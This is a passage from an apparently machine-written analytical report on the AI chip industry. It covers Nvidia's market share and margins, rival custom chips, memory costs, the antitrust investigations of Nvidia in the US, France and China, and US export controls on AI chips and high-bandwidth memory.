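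Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction. If Google's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were lower or higher than estimated by that factor, its share for the quarter would be 16 or 29 percent. Either way, Google would still rank second, well behind Nvidia and well ahead of AMD.

The estimates for Amazon are the weakest. In January 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on Amazon's data centres. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Errors of this size could easily reverse the ranking of AMD and Amazon, whose estimated shipments differed by about 2 percent.

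H100-equivalents also measure only theoretical performance, which leaves out software, memory speed and the links between chips. Epoch AI's count includes chips that owners have retired and some that have not yet been installed.

Epoch AI's newest estimates run to the middle of 2026, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone made up half of all the capacity sold, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The world total was then probably about 30 million H100-equivalents, since it was roughly 20 million at the end of 2025 and designers had shipped 4.5 million in the last quarter of that year. The 4.3 million Hopper chips in Epoch AI's earlier estimate would add about 14 percentage points to Blackwell's half, so Nvidia's total share was probably still close to 65 percent.

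Blackwell's share is much higher, at 73 percent of the world's capacity, by another Epoch AI measure, the Inference Performance Index. Google's TPU v7 had about 14 percent. The index estimates how many AI agents a chip can serve at once when each has a conversation of 262,000 tokens in memory and adds about 1,000 more per request. Performance on this task depends heavily on memory size, bandwidth and the links between chips. The index is theoretical too. When Epoch AI checked it with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, Nvidia's GB300 system reached only about half of the calculated throughput.

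Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue also doubled over the year to October 2026, so the TPU figure alone does not show that Google is gaining on Nvidia.

### Revenue from data centres

Nvidia's data-centre business was almost seven times the size of AMD's and Intel's combined in their latest quarters. Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October 2026, and the others' ended about a month earlier.

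| Company | Data-centre revenue | Growth in a year | Gross margin of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $107.6 billion | 110% | 74.8% |
| AMD | $8.55 billion | 97% | 54% |
| Intel | $7.3 billion | 78% | 43.0% |

Nvidia had 87 percent of the combined data-centre revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Intel, up from 86 percent a year earlier. The figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Arab48's *مبيعات مراكز البيانات تقفز 97% وتدفع نمو إيرادات "إيه إم دي* (2026) and Intel (2026).

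This comparison does not measure shares of the AI chip market, because AMD's revenue includes server CPUs, Intel's comes mainly from them, and Nvidia's includes network equipment. It also omits Broadcom, which reported $8.4 billion of AI chip revenue for the quarter that ended in February 2026 and expected $10.7 billion in the next, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Broadcom's AI business is therefore about as large as AMD's whole data-centre business.

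### What protects Nvidia's position

CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, includes libraries of routines that Nvidia has tuned for its own GPUs. Developers who move to another company's chip have to replace these routines, check that their models still give the same results and then optimize their speed. Most developers learned their trade on Nvidia hardware. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks which chips AI papers mention and projects that about 91 percent of the mentions in 2026 will be of Nvidia chips. That figure probably overstates how much the largest developers depend on Nvidia, because they publish little about their hardware.

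The cost of leaving CUDA matters most to small buyers. Suppose switching takes $20 million of engineers' time and a rival's chips are 30 percent cheaper. A company that would spend $1 billion on Nvidia chips would save $300 million on chips by switching, but one that would spend $30 million would save only $9 million, less than the cost of the switch. This helps explain why Nvidia's most serious rivals sell to a few very large customers.

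Nvidia's networking gives it a further advantage, because large models run on many chips at once. Its NVLink connections join the 72 GPUs in a rack closely enough to share the work of a single model. AI agents make these links more valuable. SemiAnalysis explains that an agent's requests mostly reuse earlier text, so operators have to send each request to a server that already holds the stored results for that text, or move those results quickly between servers. A rival has to match the whole system and its software as well as the chip.

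AMD now competes with Nvidia by selling a complete rack, called Helios. Broadcom competes with Nvidia in network switches. It started volume production of its newest switch in March 2026, while buyers had to wait until at least the second half of the year for Nvidia's equivalent.

Nvidia has also reserved a great deal of future supply. At the end of October 2026, it had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. Nvidia has made agreements with several packaging and substrate companies and may pay suppliers in advance so they can expand.

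Nvidia plans to make about $203 billion of these purchases in its financial year 2028, which begins early in 2027. That is almost four times AMD's annual revenue of about $54 billion, based on four times its latest quarterly revenue.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that demand already exceeds what AMD can supply. So buyers who can't get enough Nvidia chips can't simply order AMD's instead, even if their software would run on them. AMD is trying to secure more wafers, packaging and memory, but it relies on many of the same suppliers as Nvidia.

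If demand fell, Nvidia would still have to take the components it has committed to buy or negotiate a way out. It has also taken on risk from its customers. By late 2026 its guarantees exposed it to losses of up to $118 billion, of which $105 billion supports a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. It had another $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, under which it earns part of their rental income. These arrangements help customers buy more Nvidia chips than they could finance alone. Competition authorities have examined some of Nvidia's sales practices.

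### Custom chips from the cloud companies

Google and Amazon have a strong reason to design their own chips, since doing so lets them avoid paying Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPU v7, or about $5,200 per H100-equivalent. A Blackwell GPU in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks costs $33,000 to $42,000 and performs roughly 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. That comes to $13,000 to $17,000 per H100-equivalent, about three times what Google pays for the TPU.

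The two chips are much closer in production cost than in price. A TPU v7 costs between $4,600 and $5,500 to make, and a B200 costs between $5,700 and $7,300. Most of the difference in price is therefore profit. Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs is probably around 60 percent, which is high for most industries but well below Nvidia's.

Google saves less than the difference between these numbers. It pays its own engineers to design the TPU and write its software, and it buys the network equipment separately, while Epoch AI's price range for Nvidia's chips includes some of the parts around them. The saving covers these costs only for a company that uses a very large number of chips, as Google does.

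Shipments of custom AI chips are growing faster than shipments of GPUs. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware cited a forecast that custom chip shipments would rise 44.6 percent that year and GPU shipments 16.1 percent, with custom chips going into 27.8 percent of AI servers. Those numbers imply that custom chips had a share of about 24 percent in 2025. If both growth rates continued, custom chips would reach half of shipments in 2031.

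Besides Google, Broadcom's confirmed customers include Meta, the Chinese company ByteDance and OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to take 10 gigawatts of custom chips. (Companies often state large orders as the electric power the chips will draw.) Broadcom also planned to sell Google's TPUs to Anthropic.

Companies that design their own AI chips still depend on a few suppliers. Broadcom and Marvell have about 95 percent of the market for helping companies design custom AI chips. If they split it equally, its HHI would be about 4,500, and any other split would make it higher. TSMC manufactures the chips of all the large cloud companies. Custom chips therefore weaken Nvidia's position as a designer but leave buyers dependent on the same foundry and three memory makers.

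### AMD's agreements with AI developers

AMD competes with Nvidia for customers who want to buy GPUs rather than design their own. Its agreement with OpenAI began with 1 gigawatt of MI450 GPUs, to be delivered from the second half of 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *AMD'den tarihi çeyrek* (2025). By November 2026, Meta was running AMD's Helios racks, and Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Oracle were starting to use them.

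DonanımHaber's *AMD'nin veri merkezi gelirleri ikiye katlandı, hisseleri yükseldi* (2026) reports that AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and agreed to put $1 billion into a share issue by Meta. Such investments make it harder to judge demand for AMD's chips, because AMD is funding the customers who buy them. Nvidia's guarantees raise the same problem on a larger scale.

AI developers are staying with Nvidia. NVIDIA (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and an initial 1 gigawatt for Anthropic. OpenAI has arrangements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which gives it more chips during a shortage and a better bargaining position afterwards.

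AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027, with most of the increase from data centres. Nvidia expects growth of about 75 percent over nearly the same period. If both forecasts are right, AMD's data-centre revenue will rise somewhat relative to Nvidia's, but Nvidia will add far more revenue in dollars.

### Intel's place in AI chips

Intel benefits from the AI boom mainly through server CPUs. Its data-centre revenue grew 78 percent in a year, and operating profit from that business tripled to $3.0 billion. Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) reports that Intel attributes the growth to cloud companies and other customers that need more CPUs, especially for AI agents. Revenue from chips that Intel designs for particular customers more than doubled.

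Intel's own AI processors have almost no share of the market. Epoch AI tracks the leading AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, but none from Intel. Intel also has only 2 percent of the desktop graphics card market. Its large share of PC GPUs does not help it much in AI, because a small GPU inside a laptop processor does not need HBM or fast links to thousands of other chips.

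Intel's factories could matter more, because its foundry business might one day give AI chip designers an alternative to TSMC. That business had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but much of that came from making Intel's own products, and it lost $1.9 billion.

Nvidia owns shares in Intel. In September 2025 it agreed to buy $5 billion of new Intel shares, a stake of roughly 4 percent at the time. The two companies are also jointly developing data-centre and PC products that use NVLink. In 2026 Intel sold $23 billion of shares to the public, which reduced Nvidia's percentage unless Nvidia bought enough of them to maintain it.

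A stake of this size does not give Nvidia control of Intel, and they are still counted separately in the HHI. A full merger would add 2 × 56 × 23, or 2,576 points, to the index for PC GPUs. The partnership could still weaken competition, because Intel has less reason to spend heavily on its own graphics chips if it can build Nvidia's into its products. But the partnership also gives Intel money and a large customer, which may help it remain a competitor in CPUs.

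### From the price of memory to the price of a chip

Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to produce, which allows a rough calculation of how memory prices affect the price of an AI chip. The B200 carries about 190 gigabytes of HBM, which would cost $2,850 at $15 a gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's price range. The middle of the selling price range that Huang gave is $35,000.

If HBM doubles in price, the production cost rises by $2,850 to $9,250. Nvidia can respond in several ways:

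| | Before the increase | Nvidia adds the extra cost to the price | Nvidia keeps its percentage margin | Nvidia keeps its price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $6,400 | $9,250 | $9,250 | $9,250 |
| Selling price | $35,000 | $37,850 | $50,600 | $35,000 |
| Gross profit per chip | $28,600 | $28,600 | $41,350 | $25,750 |
| Gross margin | 82% | 76% | 82% | 74% |

If Nvidia passes on the higher memory cost dollar for dollar, the chip's price rises by 8 percent, or between 5 and 13 percent using the lowest and highest estimates of the HBM cost and the selling price. Nvidia's profit on each chip stays the same, but its margin falls by six points because it earns that profit on a higher price. If Nvidia kept its old percentage margin, the price would rise by $15,600, more than five times the extra memory cost.

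The calculation's 82 percent margin is higher than Nvidia's 74.8 percent. The company may sell the average B200 for less than $35,000, and it has costs that the single-chip estimate leaves out. At a 75 percent margin, the price would be $25,600, and doubling the cost of HBM would add 11 percent.

Even free HBM would lower the price of a B200 by only 8 percent if Nvidia passed on the whole saving. Cutting Nvidia's margin to the 60 percent that Broadcom probably earns on TPUs would lower the price to $16,000, less than half of the assumed price.

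Nvidia's research spending does not account for most of that margin. For the quarter ending in January 2027, the company expects about $130 billion of revenue and $11 billion of operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration. Those expenses would be about 8 percent of revenue, compared with a gross margin of over 70 percent.

Memory became more expensive in late 2026 than the calculation assumes. If HBM4 costs $4.50 per gigabit in 2027 instead of $1.50, the memory in a rack of 72 GPUs will cost nearly $500,000 more, an increase equal to 17 percent of a $3 million rack price. The reported increase of more than 15 percent in Nvidia's server prices is close to what the higher HBM price alone would add, although Nvidia may pay less under its multiyear contracts.

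Nvidia's forecasts suggest that its costs will rise by less. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, who became interim chief executive when Huang left in late 2026, said Nvidia had absorbed higher costs to honour orders at agreed prices. The company expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter that ends in January. On $130 billion of revenue, that drop equals about $4.3 billion of additional cost. New prices should then bring the margin back to 72 or 73 percent in the next financial year.

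If Nvidia raised a price from $100 to $115 and its margin settled at 72.5 percent, its implied cost would rise from $25.20 to about $31.60. Nvidia would then be passing on the full $6.40 cost increase and charging about $8.60 on top of it. The estimate is rough because Nvidia has not disclosed the size of its price changes and its margin covers many products.

### The cost of an hour of computing

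Most AI developers rent chips by the hour or sign contracts for a data centre's capacity, so the purchase price reaches them indirectly. At $3 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, each GPU and its part of the rack cost about $41,700. If the owner uses it for four years and customers rent it 80 percent of the time, it provides about 28,000 hours of paid computing:

hardware cost per hour = $41,700 ÷ (4 × 8,760 × 0.8) = $1.49

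A 15 percent increase in the price of the rack adds 22 cents an hour to the hardware cost of a GPU, which excludes electricity, buildings, staff and interest. The hourly cost depends as much on use as on price. If customers rented the GPU only 60 percent of the time, the hardware cost would rise to $1.98 an hour.

Rents can differ widely from this cost. During a shortage, owners can charge whatever the keenest customers will pay. When there are too many GPUs, owners will accept any rent above electricity and other running costs, since they have already paid for the chips.

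New generations of chips also lower the value of old ones. In Epoch AI's model, one GPU in a GB300 system can serve eight times as many agents as an H200. If both chips were plentiful, customers running agents would pay only about an eighth as much for an hour on an H200 as for an hour on a GB300 GPU. The next step, from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, brings a smaller gain of about 2.2 times, so existing chips should lose value more slowly. A continued shortage would slow the decline further.

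### Who owns the computers

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most, thanks to its TPUs.

Ownership is less concentrated than chip supply. If the five companies held equal parts of the 71 percent, they would contribute about 1,000 points to an HHI. Google's larger share makes the true figure higher, but probably still far below the 4,820 for AI chip designers.

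Many of the best-known AI developers rent most of their computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of its capacity, and it has since become part of SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic use chips that other companies own. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic together used fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind probably used slightly less than half of Google's chips.

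Neoclouds are probably the most important owners of AI chips outside the five large companies. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity in operation. Projects that governments support in their own countries made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of these projects.

Ownership of Nvidia's chips appears to have become less concentrated in 2026, judging by its sales. Revenue from the largest cloud companies grew by 71 percent in the year to October, while revenue from all other data-centre customers grew by 195 percent. The large cloud companies' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 69 to 56 percent as a result. These companies also obtained many custom chips, so their share of all AI computing capacity may have fallen much less.

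Epoch AI's (2026) ownership estimates have two weaknesses. They use 2024 figures to assign most of AMD's GPUs to Meta and Microsoft, and they assign all TPUs to Google, which becomes less accurate as Broadcom sells TPUs to others. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes separate estimates, published in September 2026, of who uses the chips. The distinction between owning and using chips matters because an owner can refuse to renew a customer's contract, but a developer with a long contract may control the chips for years.

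### How much market power explains

Nvidia's revenue rose by 103 percent in the year to October 2026, although its share of AI computing capacity hardly changed. Most of the growth came from higher demand, as cloud companies and AI developers bought many more of its chips.

Demand explains the level of Nvidia's margin far less well than it explains the margins of DRAM makers. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.6 percent in autumn 2024, 73.4 percent a year later and 74.8 percent in 2026. DRAM makers went from heavy losses to margins of about 80 percent as demand overtook supply. If the shortage had set Nvidia's prices the same way, its margin should have moved much more.

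AMD also has more orders than it can fill and earns a gross margin of 54 percent. Part of the gap between its margin and Nvidia's comes from AMD's PC and gaming chips. The rest suggests that customers will pay more for Nvidia's chips because they work better with existing software or in large systems. Some of that premium is a return on better products and some comes from the cost of switching, but the margin alone does not show how much comes from each.

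Cournot's formula assumes that firms sell identical products, which is roughly true of DRAM but not of AI chips. The margin it implies for Nvidia, about 13 times AMD's, is therefore unreliable.

A lower margin at Nvidia would not necessarily make computing cheaper during a shortage. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and cloud companies would buy them all at $50,000 per chip. If Nvidia cut its price from $35,000 to $20,000, there would still be only 100 chips. The cloud companies could charge their customers the same rent and keep the savings. AI developers would benefit only if they bought chips themselves or if the cloud companies had to compete harder for customers.

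More competition among chip designers would add little computing capacity while HBM and advanced packaging are scarce, because one more Google chip may mean one fewer from Nvidia. Buyers might still pay less for the chips.

Nvidia's market power will matter more to users of AI once supply catches up with demand. Cloud companies would then have spare chips to rent out, and cheaper chips would let them lower their rental prices. While its chips sell out, Nvidia does not have to choose between its margin and its market share. After the company's results for the October quarter, an analyst asked Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, whether it would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that she avoided a direct answer.

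## The antitrust investigations of Nvidia

Competition authorities in the United States, France and China have investigated how Nvidia sells its chips and buys other companies. American law lets a company hold two-thirds of a market and earn high margins if it got there with better products, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals. Only the Chinese authority has announced a finding, which is preliminary and made under Chinese law.

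### The US Justice Department's questions

The American investigation began under President Biden and continued under President Trump. On 28 October 2026, Reuters reported in a story carried by NDTV that the Justice Department had recently asked about Nvidia's acquisitions, its investments in other companies, its sales practices and whether it had pressured customers. Reuters relied on two unnamed people. Nvidia and the department declined to comment.

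CNBC separately confirmed that the department was looking into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, but not the specific questions it was asking, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). In November two administration officials told Semafor that an antitrust investigation was focused on Nvidia, but NDTV Profit notes that Semafor did not learn what the investigation covered. The most specific allegation, about how Nvidia allocates chips, therefore still depends on Reuters' two sources.

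Some of Nvidia's investments go to its own customers. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's financing for neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies, might expose it to an antitrust suit. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's guarantee to borrow may hesitate to order AMD's chips, even if its contract allows it to. But the guarantees also help neoclouds compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A contract that limited what else a neocloud could buy would be much stronger evidence of harm than the financing.

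The investigation was apparently still open in late November, when The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* listed it. On 2 December the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said Nvidia was "not a target of an investigation". The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) shows that he was answering a question about criminal cases over chips diverted to China, in which prosecutors treat Nvidia as a witness. Because the antitrust investigation is separate, his answer is weak evidence about it.

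Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, replacing interim chief executive Colette Kress, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

### Larger allocations for customers who buy more

Justice Department officials have explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Selling one product on condition that the buyer takes another is called tying. American courts generally ask whether the two products are separate, whether the seller required buyers of the first to take the second, whether it has market power in the first, and whether the practice affects a substantial volume of sales of the second. Offering extra chips is milder than refusing to sell, so the department would probably have to show that customers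 had little real choice.

Suppose a cloud company wants 10,000 GPUs at $35,000 each and would pay up to $50,000. Nvidia has promised it only 6,000. It now offers another 1,000 if the company also buys Nvidia's network equipment, which costs $10 million more than equally good equipment from a competitor. Each additional GPU is worth $15,000 more to the company than its price, so the offer is worth $15 million and the company accepts. In general, a customer accepts if

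a × v > e

where a is the number of extra chips, v is what each is worth to the customer above its price, and e is the extra cost of the tied equipment. If Nvidia could fill every order, the company would get its 10,000 GPUs anyway. Then a is zero, the offer is worth nothing, and the company buys the cheaper equipment.

Nvidia's control over who gets its chips gives it leverage only while they are scarce. Without a shortage, Nvidia could still tie products by refusing to sell GPUs on their own or by discounting bundles, but those terms would appear in contracts and price lists. A promise of faster or larger deliveries may leave much less written evidence.

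Economists associated with the University of Chicago have argued that a dominant seller gains little from tying. A customer who would overpay by $10 million for network equipment would also pay $10 million more for the GPUs, so Nvidia could raise the GPU price instead. But Kress has said that Nvidia absorbed higher costs to honour orders at agreed prices. A company that is unwilling to charge as much as its customers would pay for one product can use tying to collect some of the difference through another.

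Tying can also weaken a competitor in the second market. In 1990, the economist Michael Whinston showed that tying can be profitable if it deprives a rival of the sales needed to cover its fixed costs. Suppose a maker of network switches has to spend $1 billion on a new generation and earns $10,000 on each switch before that cost, so it needs to sell 100,000 to break even. If tied deals leave it with only 80,000 sales, it will drop the project, and customers will have fewer switches to choose from even after the GPU shortage ends.

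Nvidia may have had ordinary reasons to favour some customers. In February 2024 Huang told analysts that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that were not ready. A customer that orders GPUs and networking together may be able to install them sooner. Nvidia's links between chips also improve the whole system's performance. That is a good reason to sell the chips and links together, but not to give a customer fewer chips for choosing another supplier.

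Sales records alone might not show whether Nvidia tied GPU allocations to networking orders, since customers with the largest projects would probably buy more of both without any pressure. A better test would compare customers of similar size whose data centres were equally ready. Messages in which Nvidia's salespeople raised a customer's allocation after a networking order, or threatened to cut it without one, would be more direct evidence.

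### Groq, Hugging Face and the software companies

The department has also examined four of Nvidia's deals:

| Company | Its main product | Nvidia's deal |
|---|---|---|
| Run:ai | Software that shares GPUs among jobs | Purchase, completed in December 2024 |
| SchedMD | Slurm, software that schedules jobs on supercomputers | Purchase in December 2025 |
| Groq | Processors for running AI models | $20 billion licence in December 2025; Nvidia also hired its top executives |
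| Hugging Face | Platform for sharing AI models and data | $12.93 billion purchase, agreed in September 2026 |

Three of these companies do not sell AI chips, so buying them adds nothing to the HHI for that market. Even a full merger with Groq would have added little. If Groq had supplied half a percent of AI computing capacity, the HHI would have risen by 2 × 66 × 0.5, or 66 points, less than the 100-point increase at which the American agencies presume harm. The 2023 Merger Guidelines therefore include other tests, such as whether a merger entrenches a dominant company or removes a likely competitor. They also let the agencies examine a series of acquisitions together, which would be appropriate for Nvidia's many smaller deals.

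Run:ai's software reduces the time GPUs sit idle. An operator that raises its GPU utilization from 60 to 80 percent needs a quarter fewer GPUs for the same work, so the software could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. As Run:ai's owner, Nvidia would have some reason to hold the software back or make it work best with its own hardware. But Nvidia loses few sales to more efficient use while its chips are selling out, and Run:ai said it would release the software as open source. The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai in December 2024 after finding that customers had alternatives.

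Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD worried AI specialists because many supercomputers, including some that matter to national security, depend on Slurm. Nvidia could add features for its own chips before adding them for AMD's. Nvidia has promised to keep the software open and continue to support it. The open-source licence limits the harm by letting anyone copy and develop Slurm, but a competing version would need engineers who know the software well.

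Groq posed a more direct challenge. Its processors keep a model's parameters in SRAM on the chip, so they do not need HBM. But Groq's first processor had only about 230 megabytes of SRAM, so a 140-gigabyte model would need roughly 600 processors. The design is fast for certain tasks and could have helped an independent Groq grow while HBM was scarce. Nvidia now sells processors based on it, so customers have another product but one fewer independent designer.

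The form of the Groq deal also matters, because American law requires companies to notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. A non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license others, generally doesn't require notification, and neither does hiring people. The Justice Department has reportedly asked whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid a review (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). LeMagIT's *Antitrust : le rapprochement entre Groq et Nvidia remis en question* (2026) describes the same suspicion as a disguised takeover. Groq still exists and owns its technology, but it may not be much of a competitor without its leading engineers.

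The Hugging Face deal is the only one of the four that the department could still stop before completion. Developers use the platform to find, share and download open AI models. Officials have asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and how it might use the platform against rivals. Nvidia could, for example, delay support for AMD's chips in Hugging Face's software or promote models tuned for its own chips. Officials have also asked about Hugging Face's competitors, because users with good alternatives could leave if the service got worse.

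Nvidia might be tempted to favour its own chips on Hugging Face to win sales from AMD, whose data-centre revenue was running at about $34 billion a year in late 2026. If this won Nvidia sales equal to 1 percent of that, it would gain roughly $340 million of revenue a year and, at its usual margin, about $255 million of gross profit. While its chips are sold out, however, Nvidia has few to spare for AMD's customers. The temptation would be greater after the shortage, so the department has to judge the purchase partly by how Nvidia might behave several years later.

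Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with a range of chip, cloud and AI companies. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also pledged in November to keep supporting open-source AI. Users can copy most models to another site, and much of Hugging Face's software is open source. These are real protections, but developers go where other developers already publish, and a general promise of openness does not guarantee AMD's chips equal support on the day a new model appears. In the autumn, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

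### The French and Chinese cases

French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a separate case about the company. In a 2024 study of generative AI, the French competition authority warned that the industry depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. This makes CUDA a likely subject of the case, though the study does not establish what the investigators will allege.

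*France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Umberto Berkani, who leads the authority's investigations, said on 9 July 2026 that the case was nearing its end but gave no date for a decision. His staff still had to close the case or send Nvidia a statement of objections, the formal list of accusations. Boursorama's *L'enquête de l'Autorité française de la concurrence sur Nvidia* explains that Nvidia could reply to the statement before the authority's board made a final decision. Stan still described the investigation as open at the end of October. French law allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

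China's case concerns Mellanox, a maker of high-speed networking equipment that Nvidia bought for about $7 billion. China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), approved the purchase in April 2020 on several conditions. Nvidia could not force Chinese customers to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's equipment together, had to supply both on fair terms, and had to keep them compatible with other companies' products. The first of these conditions was meant to prevent much the same kind of tying that the Justice Department is now investigating.

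SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated China's antimonopoly law and the conditions of the approval. It gave no details of the violation and said it would investigate further. Nvidia replied that it complied with the law in all respects.

SAMR opened the case a week after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and announced the preliminary finding during US-China trade talks. The accusation could still be true, but without published evidence outsiders cannot tell how much of the case is legal enforcement and how much is bargaining. US export controls may have prevented Nvidia from supplying some of the products that SAMR expected it to sell.

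In November 2025 the White House announced that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, including antitrust cases. The announcement did not name Nvidia. The status of the Mellanox case in December 2026 is therefore less clear than that of the American and French investigations.

### What remedies could change

If the Justice Department proved that Nvidia had used allocations unfairly, a court could order it to allocate chips by written rules, based on criteria such as the order date and the data centre's readiness. An independent monitor could check its records. Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips and orders for 150. A rule that filled the same share of every order would give each customer two-thirds of what it ordered, whether or not it bought Nvidia's switches. Customers that had refused the tied products would get more chips than before, at the expense of those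 that had accepted them.

A court could also forbid Nvidia from making GPU sales conditional on other purchases, and require it to publish the technical information that other companies need to connect their equipment. This would help competitors such as Broadcom in network switches. It might not make AI systems cheaper in a shortage, because Nvidia could charge more for GPUs instead. In the earlier example, the cloud company would still pay up to $15,000 more per chip.

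Remedies for acquisitions are easier to apply before a deal closes. The department could sue to block the Hugging Face purchase, or accept it if Nvidia promised equal support for competing chips and let someone verify this. Groq would be harder to restore, because a court cannot order its engineers to return. Requiring Nvidia to notify the department of future licences and large hires from competitors would at least give officials time to examine the next such deal.

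None of these measures would expand TSMC's factories or increase HBM production. A court might require Nvidia to release some of the components and capacity it has reserved, but that would mainly move production to its competitors. Processors like Groq's could add some computing capacity without HBM, though they too need wafers from a foundry.

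## US export controls on AI chips and high-bandwidth memory

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and since the end of 2024 it has required them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well. These controls offer evidence on whether a rule is easier to enforce when few companies make the product. The HBM rule largely was easier to enforce. Chinese purchases collapsed once it applied, even though two of the three HBM makers are South Korean, but Chinese companies had already bought about 13 million stacks. The controls on finished AI chips, which many more parties handle, have worked less well.

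### The first chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule covered chips above a certain performance, computers containing them and some of the machines used to make the chips. In October 2023, BIS revised the performance limits and extended the licence requirement to other countries from which buyers might pass chips on to China. Since then, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for purchases anywhere in the world. BIS reminded sellers of this in May 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

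BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). This is how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The score leaves out memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can generate text. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It had far less processing power than the H100 but slightly faster memory.

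### How the HBM rule covers Korean suppliers

In December 2024, BIS placed controls on HBM itself to slow China's production of its own AI chips, which depended on imported HBM. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives this dependence as the reason for the rule.

The rule applies to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of area. A stack of 100 square millimetres reaches this limit at 200 gigabytes a second, while Micron advertises 2,800 gigabytes a second for its HBM4. Every HBM stack in production in 2024 exceeded the limit. BIS chose bandwidth per unit of area because designers could have avoided a limit on total bandwidth by using more, smaller stacks.

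The HBM rule covers only memory sold on its own. Once an HBM stack is packaged with an AI processor, the rules for AI chips apply instead.

Micron is American, but Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's HBM. BIS claims authority over their products through its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made product is subject to American export law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment was made with such technology. The product must also be on a list, to which BIS has added HBM. A seller needs an American licence to export a product that meets both conditions to China.

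Korean memory makers can't easily avoid meeting the first condition. American tools are so common in chip factories that BIS tells exporters to presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one of them. BIS wrote this presumption for a related rule on equipment, but the HBM rule relies on the same dependence on American tools. Samsung therefore needs US permission to ship an HBM stack from South Korea to China.

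The 2024 rule also changed the definition of advanced DRAM, which helps determine which Chinese factories need a licence for American equipment. The old definition depended on circuit size, so a factory could stack dies to fit more memory into the same area without meeting the definition. The new one includes DRAM with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of the stack's footprint. An eight-layer stack reaches that density with only 0.036 gigabits per square millimetre on each die.

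### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with similar memory bandwidth or similarly fast links. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. That summer the government changed course, and President Trump said it would allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

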